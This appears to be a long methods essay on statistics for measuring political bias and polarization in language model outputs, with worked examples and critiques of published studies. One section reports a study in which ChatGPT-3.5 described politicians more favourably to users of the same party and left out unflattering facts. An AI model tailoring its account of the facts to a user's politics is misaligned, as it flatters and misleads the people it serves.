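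If the scores in set A come from ten topics, the model supports five proposals and opposes five, as many voters would. The clusters may even result from the choice of proposals. Replacing each of the five proposals the model opposes with its opposite, such as "repeal the carbon tax" for "introduce a carbon tax", could turn set A into ten scores of +0.4.

If the scores come from ten runs of one prompt, the model's answers contradict each other from one run to the next. If they come from ten users, five on each side of an issue, the model may be giving each side the answers it prefers. The second case is closest to the original concern, because such answers could push the two sides further apart.

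Constraint is harder to apply to a language model, because it is a correlation across people between views on different topics, and a single model has only one average score per topic. Repeated runs can't substitute for people when each topic gets its own conversation, because chance variation in an answer about taxes is then unrelated to chance variation in an answer about guns. Measuring constraint requires many models, many user profiles, or conversations that each cover all the topics.

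### Extremity and the bimodality coefficient

The next table compares four measures on sets A and B and on two further sets of ten scores.

| Set | Scores | Standard deviation | Extremity | Bimodality coefficient | Esteban–Ray index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five +0.4, five −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B | Eight 0, one +0.894, one −0.894 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| C | Nine 0, one −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
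| D | Ten +0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | Undefined | 0 |

Extremity is the average distance from the neutral point, ignoring direction:

extremity = average of |score − neutral point|

Extremity differs between set A and set B, but it is the same for set A and set D, even though every answer in set D takes the same side. DiMaggio and colleagues raised this objection to counting extreme survey responses, since two opposed camps and a consensus at one end of the scale can produce the same count. Extremity measures how strongly a model takes sides, and the standard deviation helps show whether it takes the same side each time.

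Measuring extremity accurately also requires the right neutral point. Suppose the scorer adds 0.15 to every score and the researcher still treats zero as neutral. The extremity of set B rises from 0.18 to 0.30, because its eight neutral answers now count as mildly positive. The extremity of set A stays at 0.40, because its positive scores move away from zero by as much as its negative scores move toward it.

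The bimodality coefficient combines kurtosis with skewness, a measure of how lopsided the scores are:

skewness = average of (score − mean)³ / standard deviation³

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Sets A and B are symmetrical, so their skewness is zero and their coefficients are 1/1 = 1 and 1/5 = 0.2. Scores spread evenly over the whole scale have a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.56, and researchers usually take a higher value as a sign of two groups. The formula is undefined for set D, because it divides by a standard deviation of zero.

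The coefficient does not depend on the distance between groups and does not always reflect their sizes. Any set with exactly two distinct values has a coefficient of 1. This includes set C, even though nine neutral answers and one negative one hardly form two camps. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) shows a similar problem with sets of 100 values. A lopsided set with one peak passed the 5/9 benchmark and had a higher coefficient than a similar set with two peaks.

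The version of the formula that Pfister and colleagues recommend corrects for small samples, which changes the results a lot with only ten scores. The coefficient falls to 0.57 for set A, 0.11 for set B and 0.77 for set C, so the set with a single outlier (C) now looks more bimodal than the evenly split one (A). Eight scores, four of +0.4 and four of −0.4, are as clearly divided as eight scores can be, but their corrected coefficient is 0.48, which is below the benchmark.

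Pfister and colleagues suggest also running the dip test, which measures how far the data depart from a single-peaked distribution, and looking at the shape of the distribution when the two methods disagree. With only ten scores, a plot is probably more informative than either statistic.

### The Esteban–Ray index

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed their index in 1994 to measure polarization in incomes. They assumed that antagonism in a society grows with two things: how strongly people identify with others like themselves, and how alienated they feel from people who are different. Larger groups produce more identification, and greater distances produce more alienation. If p is a group's share of the population and y is its position, then:

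Esteban–Ray index = K × Σ pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The sum counts every pair of groups twice, once in each direction. The constant K sets the scale, and α sets how much identification matters. Both are 1 in these examples. In set A, each group has a share of 0.5 and the groups are 0.8 apart, so each direction contributes 0.5² × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, and the index is 0.20. The same calculation for set B gives 0.13.

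The exponent α distinguishes the index from a measure of spread. If α were zero and the distances were squared, the formula would give twice the variance, which is 0.32 for both sets. With α above zero, polarization can rise while the spread falls. Suppose six scores are −0.6, two are +0.5 and two are +0.7. Moving the four positive scores to +0.6 slightly lowers the standard deviation, from 0.591 to 0.588. But it also merges two small groups into one larger group, which raises the index from 0.23 to 0.29.

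The idea of identification is hard to justify for a model's answers. About 86% of the index for set B comes from the eight neutral answers, because the formula treats them as a large, united group that feels alienated from the two outliers. Moderate voters may well resent both extremes, but a model's answers can't feel united or alienated.

The index also needs well-defined groups. If the ten scores in set A differed from one another by a thousandth of a point, each would count as its own group with a share of 0.1, and the index would fall from 0.20 to about 0.04. *Polarization* (Duclos, Esteban and Ray, 2004) develops a version for continuous distributions, in which the density of scores around a position replaces the group's share. This version suits fine-grained sentiment scores better, but the researcher has to choose how much to smooth the distribution.

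In *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025) argue that the original index is too restrictive. Esteban and Ray allowed groups to contain fractions of a person, which ruled out many other formulas that satisfy their principles. Without that assumption, alienation can grow faster than distance. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol give pairs of societies that the original index ranks against intuition and the broader family of formulas can rank correctly. A researcher who drops one of the principles can also let alienation level off beyond a certain distance. That could suit sentiment scores if readers see little difference between −0.8 and −1, but it adds another choice that can change the ranking of models.

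### BIPOLAR and the war in Ukraine

Some researchers use "polarization" to mean division in the topic rather than among the scores. *BIPOLAR* (Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík, 2025) describes its sentiment metrics as polarization-sensitive because they compare how a model treats two sides in a conflict. The models score short statements supplied by the researchers and don't write about the conflict themselves, so the method tests them as scorers, as the name-swapping experiments do.

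The researchers first choose two opposed sides and a list of event types. For the war between Russia and Ukraine, they used 15 types from CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, including "cooperate", "threaten" and "fight". Each type contains pairs of opposed positive and negative events, such as calling for peace and calling for war. Each event appears once with Russia and once with Ukraine. The full method also varies the tense and whether the country acts or is acted upon, but the case study used only present-tense statements in which the country acts.

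Each model then rated the statements from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). The invented scores below illustrate two informative kinds of difference between these ratings.

| Event | Ukraine | Russia | Ukraine minus Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for peace | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Calls for war | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Peace minus war | 55 | 65 | |

The right-hand column is what Filip and colleagues call bias, which they calculate for each event type:

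bias = mean score for Ukraine − mean score for Russia

The bottom row measures how sharply the model distinguishes good conduct from bad. A model can do so sharply and still treat both countries alike, so a large value in that row is not evidence of bias.

All five models rated Ukraine higher on average for both positive and negative events. They also separated positive from negative events more sharply when the statements concerned Russia, as in the invented scores. To compare the models, Filip and colleagues summed the absolute values of their biases.

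| Model | Positive statements | Negative statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 149 | 291 | 440 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 1,230 | 1,475 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 610 | 1,045 | 1,655 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 830 | 980 | 1,810 |
| Mistral 7B | 622 | 1,490 | 2,112 |

These figures can't be sums over 15 event types, although the paper's formula implies that they are. If they were, Mistral's total of 1,490 would mean an average gap of 99 points on a 100-point scale, which doesn't fit the results the paper describes. They are probably sums over individual statements, so the table is useful only for ranking the models. The top of the ranking is also uncertain, because Mistral has the highest total but the paper's text describes Gemini as the most biased model in almost all categories.

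Removing the signs also hides the direction of the bias. A model that favors Ukraine by 10 points on one event type and Russia by 10 on another has a total of 20, although its average bias is zero. This happened to some extent in the results, since the models favored Russia in positive statements about fighting.

Filip and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores for the two countries using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and highest when they have no scores in common. Llama 3 had six strongly divergent event types and Claude had none, even though Claude's total bias was almost four times as large. This may be because the divergence, like entropy, ignores the distance between scores. If a model always gave Ukraine 45 and Russia 40, the divergence would be as high as if it always gave them 90 and 10. The models mostly answered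 in multiples of five, so even a small gap between the countries could easily produce a high divergence.

The event types with the largest biases were mostly those on which the models differed most, so the models did not share one pattern of bias. Every model gave much lower scores to positive statements about Russia when asked to respond as a Ukrainian citizen, but presenting the statements in Russian or Ukrainian had far less effect.

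All five models are old, and the meaning of the bias is debatable. A model scoring only the wording should give both countries the same score, but these models were also told to score the sentiment of the event. "Russia is withdrawing its troops" and "Ukraine is withdrawing its troops" describe events with very different consequences, so part of the gap may be a judgment about the war rather than a scoring error.

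### The opposed-prompt gap

Researchers can also ask a model to write for each side and compare the results:

opposed-prompt gap = average score of texts requested in favor − average score of texts requested against

Measuring the gap requires scoring sentiment toward the same target in every text and knowing which request produced each text. For set A, the gap is 0.8 if the five requests in favor produced the scores of +0.4 and the five requests against produced the scores of −0.4. For set B, the gap is 0.36 if the positive outlier came from a request in favor and the negative one from a request against. If both outliers came from requests in favor, the gap is 0.

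A large gap in scores can mean that the model is following instructions, even if it looks like polarization. Suppose a user asks for an essay in favor of gun control and then for one against it. The table shows four ways a model might respond, with invented scores for how favorable each response is to gun control.

| What the model does | Essay for | Essay against | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
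| Argues warmly for whichever side the user requests | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Argues for gun control but hedges when asked to oppose it | +0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Presents both sides whatever the request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Argues for gun control whatever the request | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |

A researcher who treated the gap as a fault would rank the model that most readily follows requests worst and give a perfect score to one that argues for gun control whatever the request. The midpoint between the two scores is a better indicator of favoritism. Models often behave like the one in the top row, as all six did in the Swedish election study.

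The gap is more worrying when the prompt reveals the user's opinion without asking for a one-sided text. If the model gives opposite answers to "I support gun control. Does it reduce deaths?" and "I oppose gun control. Does it reduce deaths?", it is adapting its account of the evidence to the user.

A scorer that doesn't measure sentiment toward a specific target could miss the gap entirely. An essay praising gun control for saving children and an essay praising gun ownership as a proud tradition might both have a tone of +0.6, so the measured gap would be zero.

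The gap between two sentiment scores doesn't show whether the texts take opposite sides. Scores of +0.8 and +0.2 are as far apart as +0.3 and −0.3, but only the second pair has opposite signs. *SWEAT* (Bianchi, Nicoli et al., 2021) makes this distinction when comparing two collections of texts. It measures how closely each collection associates a topic with positive and negative words, and treats opposite signs as polarization and anything else as a plain difference. In its comparison of Italian newspapers, words connected with Silvio Berlusconi had more positive associations in *Il Giornale*, which he indirectly owned, than in the more left-leaning *La Repubblica*.

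### Equal help for both sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that also uses opposed requests but compares the quality of the responses instead of their sentiment. A model scores poorly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, regardless of which side gets the weaker response. Writing an excellent partisan essay for each side scores well, even though the opposed-prompt gap is large.

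The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics in US politics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both responses and decides whether response A is better, response B is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the criteria depend on the task. The grader judges arguments on their evidence and persuasiveness, for example, and stories on their originality and execution. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

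| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These results are from November 2025, and all six models are now more than a year old. The test conditions also differed: Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's system prompt included guidance on political balance, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly come from this difference.

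The percentage does not show which party a model favors, if any. Llama 4's 66% means that the grader did not judge the responses similarly helpful in about a third of pairs, but the better response in those pairs could always have gone to the same party or been split evenly between the two. Reporting how often each party received the better response would distinguish these cases.

Refusals need a separate measure, because a model that refused both requests could count as equally unhelpful to each side. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, and Grok 4 refused almost no requests. The test also measures how often responses acknowledge opposing views, which Claude Opus 4.1 did most often, in 46% of its responses. This measure reflects style rather than fairness, since a model can treat both sides alike whether it adds caveats to every essay or to none.

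Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. But high agreement is easy to reach when most pairs are even-handed, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55. Llama 4's score differed most between graders. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

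When a model is asked to argue a case, equal quality is a better standard than a small gap because it doesn't penalize the model for arguing well. This standard is less convincing when the evidence is lopsided. A grader that rewards reputable statistics will favor the essay whose side has more of them, even if the model put the same effort into both. Calling this bias would encourage developers to weaken the better-supported essay or exaggerate the evidence in the other.

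### Different answers for different users

Affective polarization is hostility toward people on the other political side. *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) was an early test of whether chatbots could contribute to it. Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked it to describe a politician or news outlet. The prompts covered nine presidential candidates, 101 senators and 39 outlets, and the model answered each prompt 100 times for each party.

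Descriptions of Republican and Democratic politicians were generally more positive for users of the same party. The same effect was strong for right-leaning outlets, weaker for left-leaning outlets, and not significant for centrist outlets. When Lazovich used five categories of user, from very liberal to very conservative, sentiment fell as the political distance between the user and the senator or outlet grew, and it fell more for senators and outlets to the user's right.

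The answers also differed in content. The most positive description of Donald Trump, written for a Republican, left out both impeachments, while the most negative, written for a Democrat, included them. They scored 0.999 and 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they were the two most extreme answers out of 200. The scorer was also a two-class classifier, so the scores measure its confidence that an answer is positive rather than how positive it is.

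CITP's 2026 audit of real ChatGPT accounts found only a slight shift toward the user's own party and no substantial change in tone. This is compatible with Lazovich's result, because Lazovich tested a much older model and stated the user's party outright, while the audit relied on what ChatGPT had retained from earlier conversations.

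## Average and polarization in a study of headlines about Pakistan

In *Probing Politico-Economic Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) published an average and a polarization score for each of four models, based on headlines the models wrote about contested issues in Pakistan. They concluded that Claude was the most positive model, GPT-4 the most consistent in tone and Gemini "the most polarizing". The averages are fairly easy to interpret, but the polarization scores are harder because the preprint never defines them.

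### Producing and scoring the headlines

The method comes from *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Bang, Chen and colleagues tested eleven open-source models on issues such as reproductive rights and climate change. They examined both the content and the style of the text, and called the style part "lexical polarity". Nadeem and colleagues adapted this approach to Pakistan, and separately had 13 models answer a translated Political Compass questionnaire. They chose headlines because a headline puts the main message and tone of a story into one line.

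The 11 topics were same-sex marriage and LGBTQ rights, blasphemy laws, education, press freedom, abortion, the death penalty, climate change, language policy, welfare, the rights of religious minorities, and policing and surveillance. For each topic, each model wrote 1,000 supportive and 1,000 opposing headlines in each of five languages: Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Balochi and Pashto. That makes 22,000 headlines per language, 110,000 per model and 440,000 in total. (The paper gives the total as about 444,340 in one place and 440,340 in another.)

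The models were Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Chat. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are more useful as an example of how to read such numbers than as a guide to current chatbots.

Nadeem and colleagues used a version of the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, with extra training for Urdu sentiment, to label each headline as positive, neutral or negative. They wanted to measure sentiment toward the people and institutions in each headline, but a classifier of this kind normally scores the whole text, so the labels probably reflect the headline's overall tone.

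The tone of these headlines can easily differ from their stance. One of DeepSeek's supportive headlines about abortion, translated from Urdu, reads "Restrictions on abortion are a threat to women's health". One of GPT-4's opposing headlines, translated from Pashto, is an appeal to readers not to forget "the sacred right of life". A scorer that measures tone could well rate the supportive headline as negative and the opposing one as positive.

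### The averages

| Model | Average polarity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.080 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4 | +0.070 | 0.510 |
| DeepSeek | +0.060 | 0.610 |
| Gemini | +0.030 | 0.630 |

Average polarity is another name for average sentiment. Nadeem and colleagues interpret the four positive values as a generally positive way of presenting the issues. But all four are close to zero, as expected when half the requests ask for support and half for opposition.

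The plus signs on the four published averages are also weak evidence, because a scorer that rated every headline 0.08 too high would produce the same figures if the true averages were neutral or slightly negative.

The passage that reports the scores doesn't specify whether they cover all five languages or only Urdu, the language of the study's chart of individual topics.

### Three candidates for the polarization score

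The text and appendices of the preprint contain no formula for polarization, and their descriptions of it point in different directions.

The polarization scores are implausibly large for standard deviations of the 11 topic averages, although the passage that reports them suggests a standard deviation by describing Gemini as having the highest variability in sentiment across topics. DeepSeek's average is 0.06, so a standard deviation of 0.61 would mean, for example, that about half of its topics averaged +0.67 and the rest −0.55. Each topic has equal numbers of supportive and opposing headlines. Even if every supportive headline on the more positive topics scored +1, the opposing headlines on those topics would have to average +0.34, which could happen only if tone depended far more on the topic than on the side the model was asked to take.

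A standard deviation over individual headlines is more plausible. With three labels, the share of headlines that are positive or negative equals the variance plus the square of the average. That share is 0.63² + 0.03², or about 40%, for Gemini and about 27% for GPT-4. Both figures are believable, but such a standard deviation would measure variability among all headlines rather than across topics.

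In a chart of DeepSeek's Urdu headlines, polarization seems to mean extremity, the average distance from the neutral point. The caption describes the topics as ranked by "opinion extremity", with colored dots for positive or negative sentiment. Since the dots show direction separately, the ranking presumably ignores it, as extremity does. Same-sex marriage ranked highest, with positive sentiment. Abortion, the death penalty and blasphemy laws also had high polarization, but with negative sentiment.

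The best numerical clue is in another appendix passage, which gives DeepSeek's polarity rate as +35% for supportive headlines and −26% for opposing ones. The difference is 0.35 − (−0.26) = 0.61, exactly DeepSeek's polarization score. This suggests that polarization is the opposed-prompt gap, the average for supportive headlines minus the average for opposing ones. The other two measures, average distance from zero and standard deviation, both give 0.305 when applied to the two rates.

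This inference is based on one model, and the match could be a coincidence. If DeepSeek's score could have been any two-decimal number from 0.40 to 0.80, an accidental match would happen about one time in 40. The supportive and opposing rates for the other three models would show whether the inference is correct.

There is also a problem with the average. With equal numbers of supportive and opposing headlines, DeepSeek's average should be the midpoint of the two rates:

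(0.35 − 0.26) / 2 = 0.045

The published average is 0.060. Rounding can't explain why this is higher than the midpoint of the rates, because the midpoint of the unrounded rates could be at most 0.050, and an average that rounds to 0.06 must be at least 0.055. A scored set with about 10% more supportive headlines than opposing ones would produce the published average. The paper's conflicting totals make such an imbalance possible, but nothing confirms it.

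The two rates could also be shares of headlines, with "−26%" meaning that 26% were negative and the other rate meaning that 35% were positive. If those shares described all of DeepSeek's headlines, the extremity would be 0.35 + 0.26 = 0.61. But the average would be 0.35 − 0.26 = 0.09, which is further from the published 0.060 than the midpoint is. The passage also ties each rate to one side's headlines, which better fits reading the rates as a gap.

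Nadeem and colleagues use "polarized" in yet another sense for headlines about religious minorities, calling the opposing headlines alone "more polarized" than the supportive ones. A gap between opposed prompts requires both groups, so here the word must mean something like a wider mix of positive and negative tone. The paper may not use "polarization" consistently.

The peer-reviewed version, *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2026), appeared in July 2026, and according to its abstract, the code and dataset are available. Anyone who scores the headlines with the same classifier can calculate each model's standard deviation, extremity and gap, then check which of the three matches the published scores.

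### What "the most polarizing" would mean

Two of these measures would let readers work out more detailed results. If polarization is extremity and every headline scored +1, 0 or −1, polarization equals the share of positive headlines plus the share of negative ones. Average polarity is the positive share minus the negative share, so readers can calculate the positive, negative and neutral shares from the two published numbers. If polarization is the opposed-prompt gap and each side has the same number of headlines, adding half the gap to the overall average gives the supportive average, and subtracting it gives the opposing average.

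| Model | If extremity: positive / neutral / negative | If gap: supportive / opposing average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29% / 49% / 22% | +0.325 / −0.185 |
| Claude | 31.5% / 45% / 23.5% | +0.355 / −0.195 |
| DeepSeek | 33.5% / 39% / 27.5% | +0.365 / −0.245 |
| Gemini | 33% / 37% / 30% | +0.345 / −0.285 |

The figures in the last column for DeepSeek miss its published rates by 0.015 each, which is the same mismatch as in the average.

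Gemini wrote fewer neutral headlines than the other models, which is the relevant comparison if polarization means extremity. A user might find its headlines more dramatic, whichever side they favored. Under this definition, calling Gemini the most polarizing would be defensible only if "polarizing" means emotional.

If polarization means the difference in tone between responses to opposed prompts, the conclusion almost reverses. Nadeem and colleagues explicitly asked for opposing headlines, so Gemini, whose two sets differed most in tone, may only have followed the instructions most fully. GPT-4, which they praise for its balanced tone, would be the model whose supportive and opposing headlines sounded most alike, either because it hedged or because it argued both sides in calmer language.

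A standard deviation over individual headlines would combine differences between topics, between requested sides and among headlines written for the same request. For DeepSeek, two equal groups with averages of +0.35 and −0.26 have a variance between them of 0.305², or about 0.09. The requested side would therefore account for about a quarter of the total variance of 0.61², or about 0.37. The rest would come from the topics, the languages and differences within each set of headlines. The standard deviation alone doesn't show whether Gemini's larger spread came from the requested side, which would again mean that the model followed instructions, or from the topics, which might mean that Gemini is harsher about some issues than others.

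### How far the two rankings differ

The order from most to least positive on average is Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini. The order from least to most polarized is the same except that Claude and GPT-4 swap places, so the polarization ranking adds little else to the average ranking.

The swap depends on an average difference of 0.01. All eight scores are published to three decimals and end in zero, which suggests that Nadeem and colleagues rounded them to two. If so, the true difference between Claude and GPT-4 could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

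The scores also have no error bars, although Nadeem and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the questionnaire part of the study. The models wrote the headlines in batches, and a model that has just written nine headlines about protests is likely to write a tenth, so its 110,000 headlines contain much less information than the same number of independent ones. If the headlines were independent, chance would typically move a model's average by only about 0.002, and a difference of 0.01 would be clear, but their similarity makes such a difference less certain. With only 11 topics, a different list could also easily reverse so small a difference.

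The difference in polarization between Claude and GPT-4 is larger, at 0.04, but it has no error bar either. The gap of 0.12 between Gemini and GPT-4 is the most likely to appear again if the study were repeated.

Gemini's low average and high polarization may also have the same cause. In both reconstructions, the models differ mainly in their negative headlines. Gemini and Claude have similar shares of positive headlines (33% and 31.5%), but Gemini has more negative ones (30% against 23.5%). If the scores are gaps, the two models' supportive headlines are about equally positive, but Gemini's opposing headlines are more negative by 0.09. More negative text both lowers the average and raises the polarization score, so treating the two results as separate findings about Gemini would count one difference twice.

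### Errors from the scorer

Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that their sentiment and entity-recognition tools were trained mainly on English and may be less accurate in Pakistani languages. The extra training in Urdu should help with Urdu headlines, but it helps less with Balochi or Pashto, which have much of their own vocabulary.

Native speakers checked whether about 200 headlines per topic were in correct language and made sense. They did not rate sentiment, so their high approval rate (98.5% for meaning) is not evidence that the sentiment scorer worked.

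The effect of the scorer's errors depends on how the polarization score is defined. Random errors would barely affect an opposed-prompt gap, because it is a difference between two averages, but they would inflate extremity and the standard deviation. If the scorer were less accurate on Gemini's phrasing than on GPT-4's, Gemini could look more polarized for that reason alone.

Compression would shrink the gap, and could do so by different amounts in each language.

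### Labels that change sides

A more basic problem is that some of the labels used to tell each model what to support or oppose contradict the paper's English definitions. An English table defines the supportive side on blasphemy laws as reforming them and the opposing side as preserving them. In Urdu, the supportive label means "strong support for strict blasphemy laws", and the opposing label means being against their strictness. The Pashto, Punjabi and Sindhi labels have the same reversal. The paper prints no Balochi labels.

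The meaning of the supportive label also differs between languages for policing. In English, it means support for reforming the police and limiting surveillance. In Pashto, Punjabi and Sindhi, it means support for a strong system of security and law, while the opposing label means objection to unnecessary control of personal freedom. In Urdu, the supportive label means support for both police reform and surveillance, so it matches neither side of the English table.

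Swapping the two labels on a topic reverses the sign of that topic's gap. It doesn't change the average, the standard deviation or the extremity, because these combine the headlines from both sides. If every topic had a gap of 0.61 and the English table reversed the labels for one topic, a researcher who sorted the headlines by that table would get an average gap of 0.50 over the 11 topics. With two reversed topics, the average gap would be 0.39. Nothing in the paper indicates that Nadeem and colleagues made this error in their calculations, but anyone who reuses the headlines with the English table could.

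The reversal matters more for political conclusions. Nadeem and colleagues report that DeepSeek opposed blasphemy laws, one of the most dangerous subjects in Pakistani politics. The Urdu labels define opposition as objecting to strict laws, while the English table defines it as the opposite position, wanting to keep the laws as they are.

Some labels also describe different debates in the two languages. The English table contrasts modern with religious education, while the Urdu opposing label is for harsh criticism of the current education system, which a supporter of modern education might offer too. "Harsh criticism" requires negative language, and "preserve religious education" does not. The wording of the labels would therefore cause part of any gap in tone on this topic, even if the model had no preference about education. Translating the labels back into English before collecting the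 headlines would probably have exposed both the reversed sides and the changed subject.

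## Why average and spread can diverge

Suppose three models, Flat, Split and Warm, each answer questions on ten contested topics. Flat always scores 0, Split scores +0.8 on five topics and −0.8 on the other five, and Warm always scores +0.3.

| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Warm | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

If researchers rank the models by how far the average lies from zero, Warm looks the most one-sided, and Flat and Split tie. If they rank by standard deviation, Split varies most, and Flat and Warm tie. Ranking by extremity separates all three, with Split highest and Flat lowest. A person who asks about a single topic gets a strongly one-sided answer from Split, even though its average is as neutral as Flat's.

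In the study of headlines about Pakistan, four models ranked in almost the same order by average and by polarization score, but the formulas don't guarantee that the rankings will match.

### How much spread an average allows

Each score is the average plus a deviation from it. Squaring both sides and averaging over all the scores gives:

average squared score = average² + variance

The average squared score equals the squared mean plus the variance, which gives 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 for Split and 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 for Warm. A large average squared score can therefore come from a steady lean, wide swings around zero, or some of each.

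On a scale from −1 to +1, no squared score can exceed 1, so their average can't either. It follows that:

0 ≤ variance ≤ 1 − average²

| Average | Highest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| +0.3 or −0.3 | 0.95 |
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.87 |
| +0.8 or −0.8 | 0.60 |
| +0.95 or −0.95 | 0.31 |

When a model's average is near either end of the scale, the spread has to be small. A model with an average of +0.95 can't have a standard deviation above 0.31, so a low standard deviation is not separate evidence of consistency. Published averages on political topics tend to be much closer to zero, where almost any spread is possible.

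A model reaches the upper limit only if every score is +1 or −1, which is always the case in surveys that allow two answers and code them as +1 and −1. The variance then equals 1 − average², so it adds no information beyond the average.

The average and standard deviation together limit extremity but don't determine it, so sets A and B in the discussion of polarization could differ in extremity. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so extremity is at least the average squared score. It is at most the square root of that average. For sets A and B, the limits are 0.16 and 0.40. Set A reaches the upper limit, and a set with 8% of answers at +1, 8% at −1 and the rest at 0 would reach the lower one.

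### Similar averages and different spreads in PoliticsBench

*PoliticsBench*, the role-play test of eight models, includes two pairs in which both models have nearly the same average but very different spreads. The test scores political lean rather than sentiment, but the same arithmetic applies to sentiment scores.

Each of its 20 scenarios puts the model in a situation such as a union drive at work or a city's decision to become a sanctuary for migrants. Over four stages, the model must give its first reaction, weigh conflicting loyalties, state its non-negotiable demands before a deadline, and, once the matter is settled, describe what it sacrificed. At every stage, the model writes both private thoughts and a reply to the other people in the scenario.

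Three judge models (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rate each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five traits count as liberal, such as egalitarianism, and five as conservative, such as deference to authority. The benchmark combines the ratings as follows:

overall score = Σ weight × (rating − 10)

Liberal traits have positive weights and conservative traits have negative ones. The weights sum to zero and their absolute values sum to 10, which produces the scale from −100 to +100.

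The last column below is calculated from the other two as √(mean² + standard deviation²). This is the square root of the average squared score, a typical distance from zero for a single scenario.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Typical distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.64 | 19.84 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek | 37.32 | 25.38 | 45.1 |
| GPT | 29.11 | 8.13 | 30.2 |
| Gemini | 28.43 | 15.82 | 32.5 |
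| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 26.10 | 17.02 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, base | 25.71 | 8.22 | 27.0 |
| Claude | 24.79 | 12.98 | 28.0 |
| Grok | −7.81 | 30.83 | 31.8 |

GPT's and Gemini's average scores differ by less than a point, but Gemini's scores vary about twice as much across scenarios. If the scores follow a bell curve, 95% of GPT's fall between about +13 and +45, and 95% of Gemini's fall between −3 and +59. GPT's answers would almost always be moderately liberal, while Gemini's would range from neutral to strongly liberal. The two Qwen models also have nearly equal means, but the instruction-tuned model's scores vary about twice as much as the base model's. Again assuming a bell curve, two models with equal true spreads would show a twofold difference in spread over 20 scenarios less than 1% of the time.

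The comparison has some weaknesses. GPT's and Gemini's averages may be close only for some of the answers. A separate table of trait ratings, which seems to include answers from outside the four stages, gives overall scores of 24.47 for GPT and 14.18 for Gemini. The same table lists the Qwen models as "A22B" and "A22B-2507", which suggests two releases of the same model rather than versions before and after instruction tuning.

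Grok's mean is the closest to zero, yet its typical distance from zero is slightly larger than GPT's. Its positions on individual topics suggest that liberal and conservative scores partly cancel out in the mean. Grok opposed a $25 minimum wage, a carbon tax and a halfway house in the neighborhood. But in a scenario about police cameras, it played a defender of privacy who deferred very little to authority, and one judge's ratings for that scenario work out to about +18 overall.

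### Why Grok's average does not show neutrality

A wide spread also makes an average less certain. The standard error, which estimates how far chance typically moves an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. For Grok, it is 30.83 / √20 = 6.89. The mean of −7.81 is 1.13 standard errors from zero. If Grok's true average were zero, a mean at least this far from zero would occur 27% of the time (p = 0.27).

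The 95% confidence interval for Grok's average runs from about −22 to +7, so the data are compatible with a true average of zero but also with a clear conservative lean. Estimating the average to within 5 points would take about 150 scenarios for Grok but only about 13 for GPT, because GPT's scores vary much less. A model with erratic answers can therefore pass a test for bias just because the test has too few scenarios.

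Zero may not be the right neutral point. Before the main test, the judges scored three control texts. A clearly left-leaning text averaged +50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one +15.5. Measured from the balanced text, Grok's mean is −7.81 − 15.5 = −23.3, which is 3.4 standard errors from neutral (p ≈ 0.003). The other seven models still lean left, but by less. Grok changes from the closest model to neutral to the furthest, slightly further than Llama at +23.1.

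This calculation is only an illustration, because it rests on one control text. The judges agreed closely about that text (the standard deviation of their scores was 1.59), but that doesn't show how much scores would vary across balanced texts on different topics.

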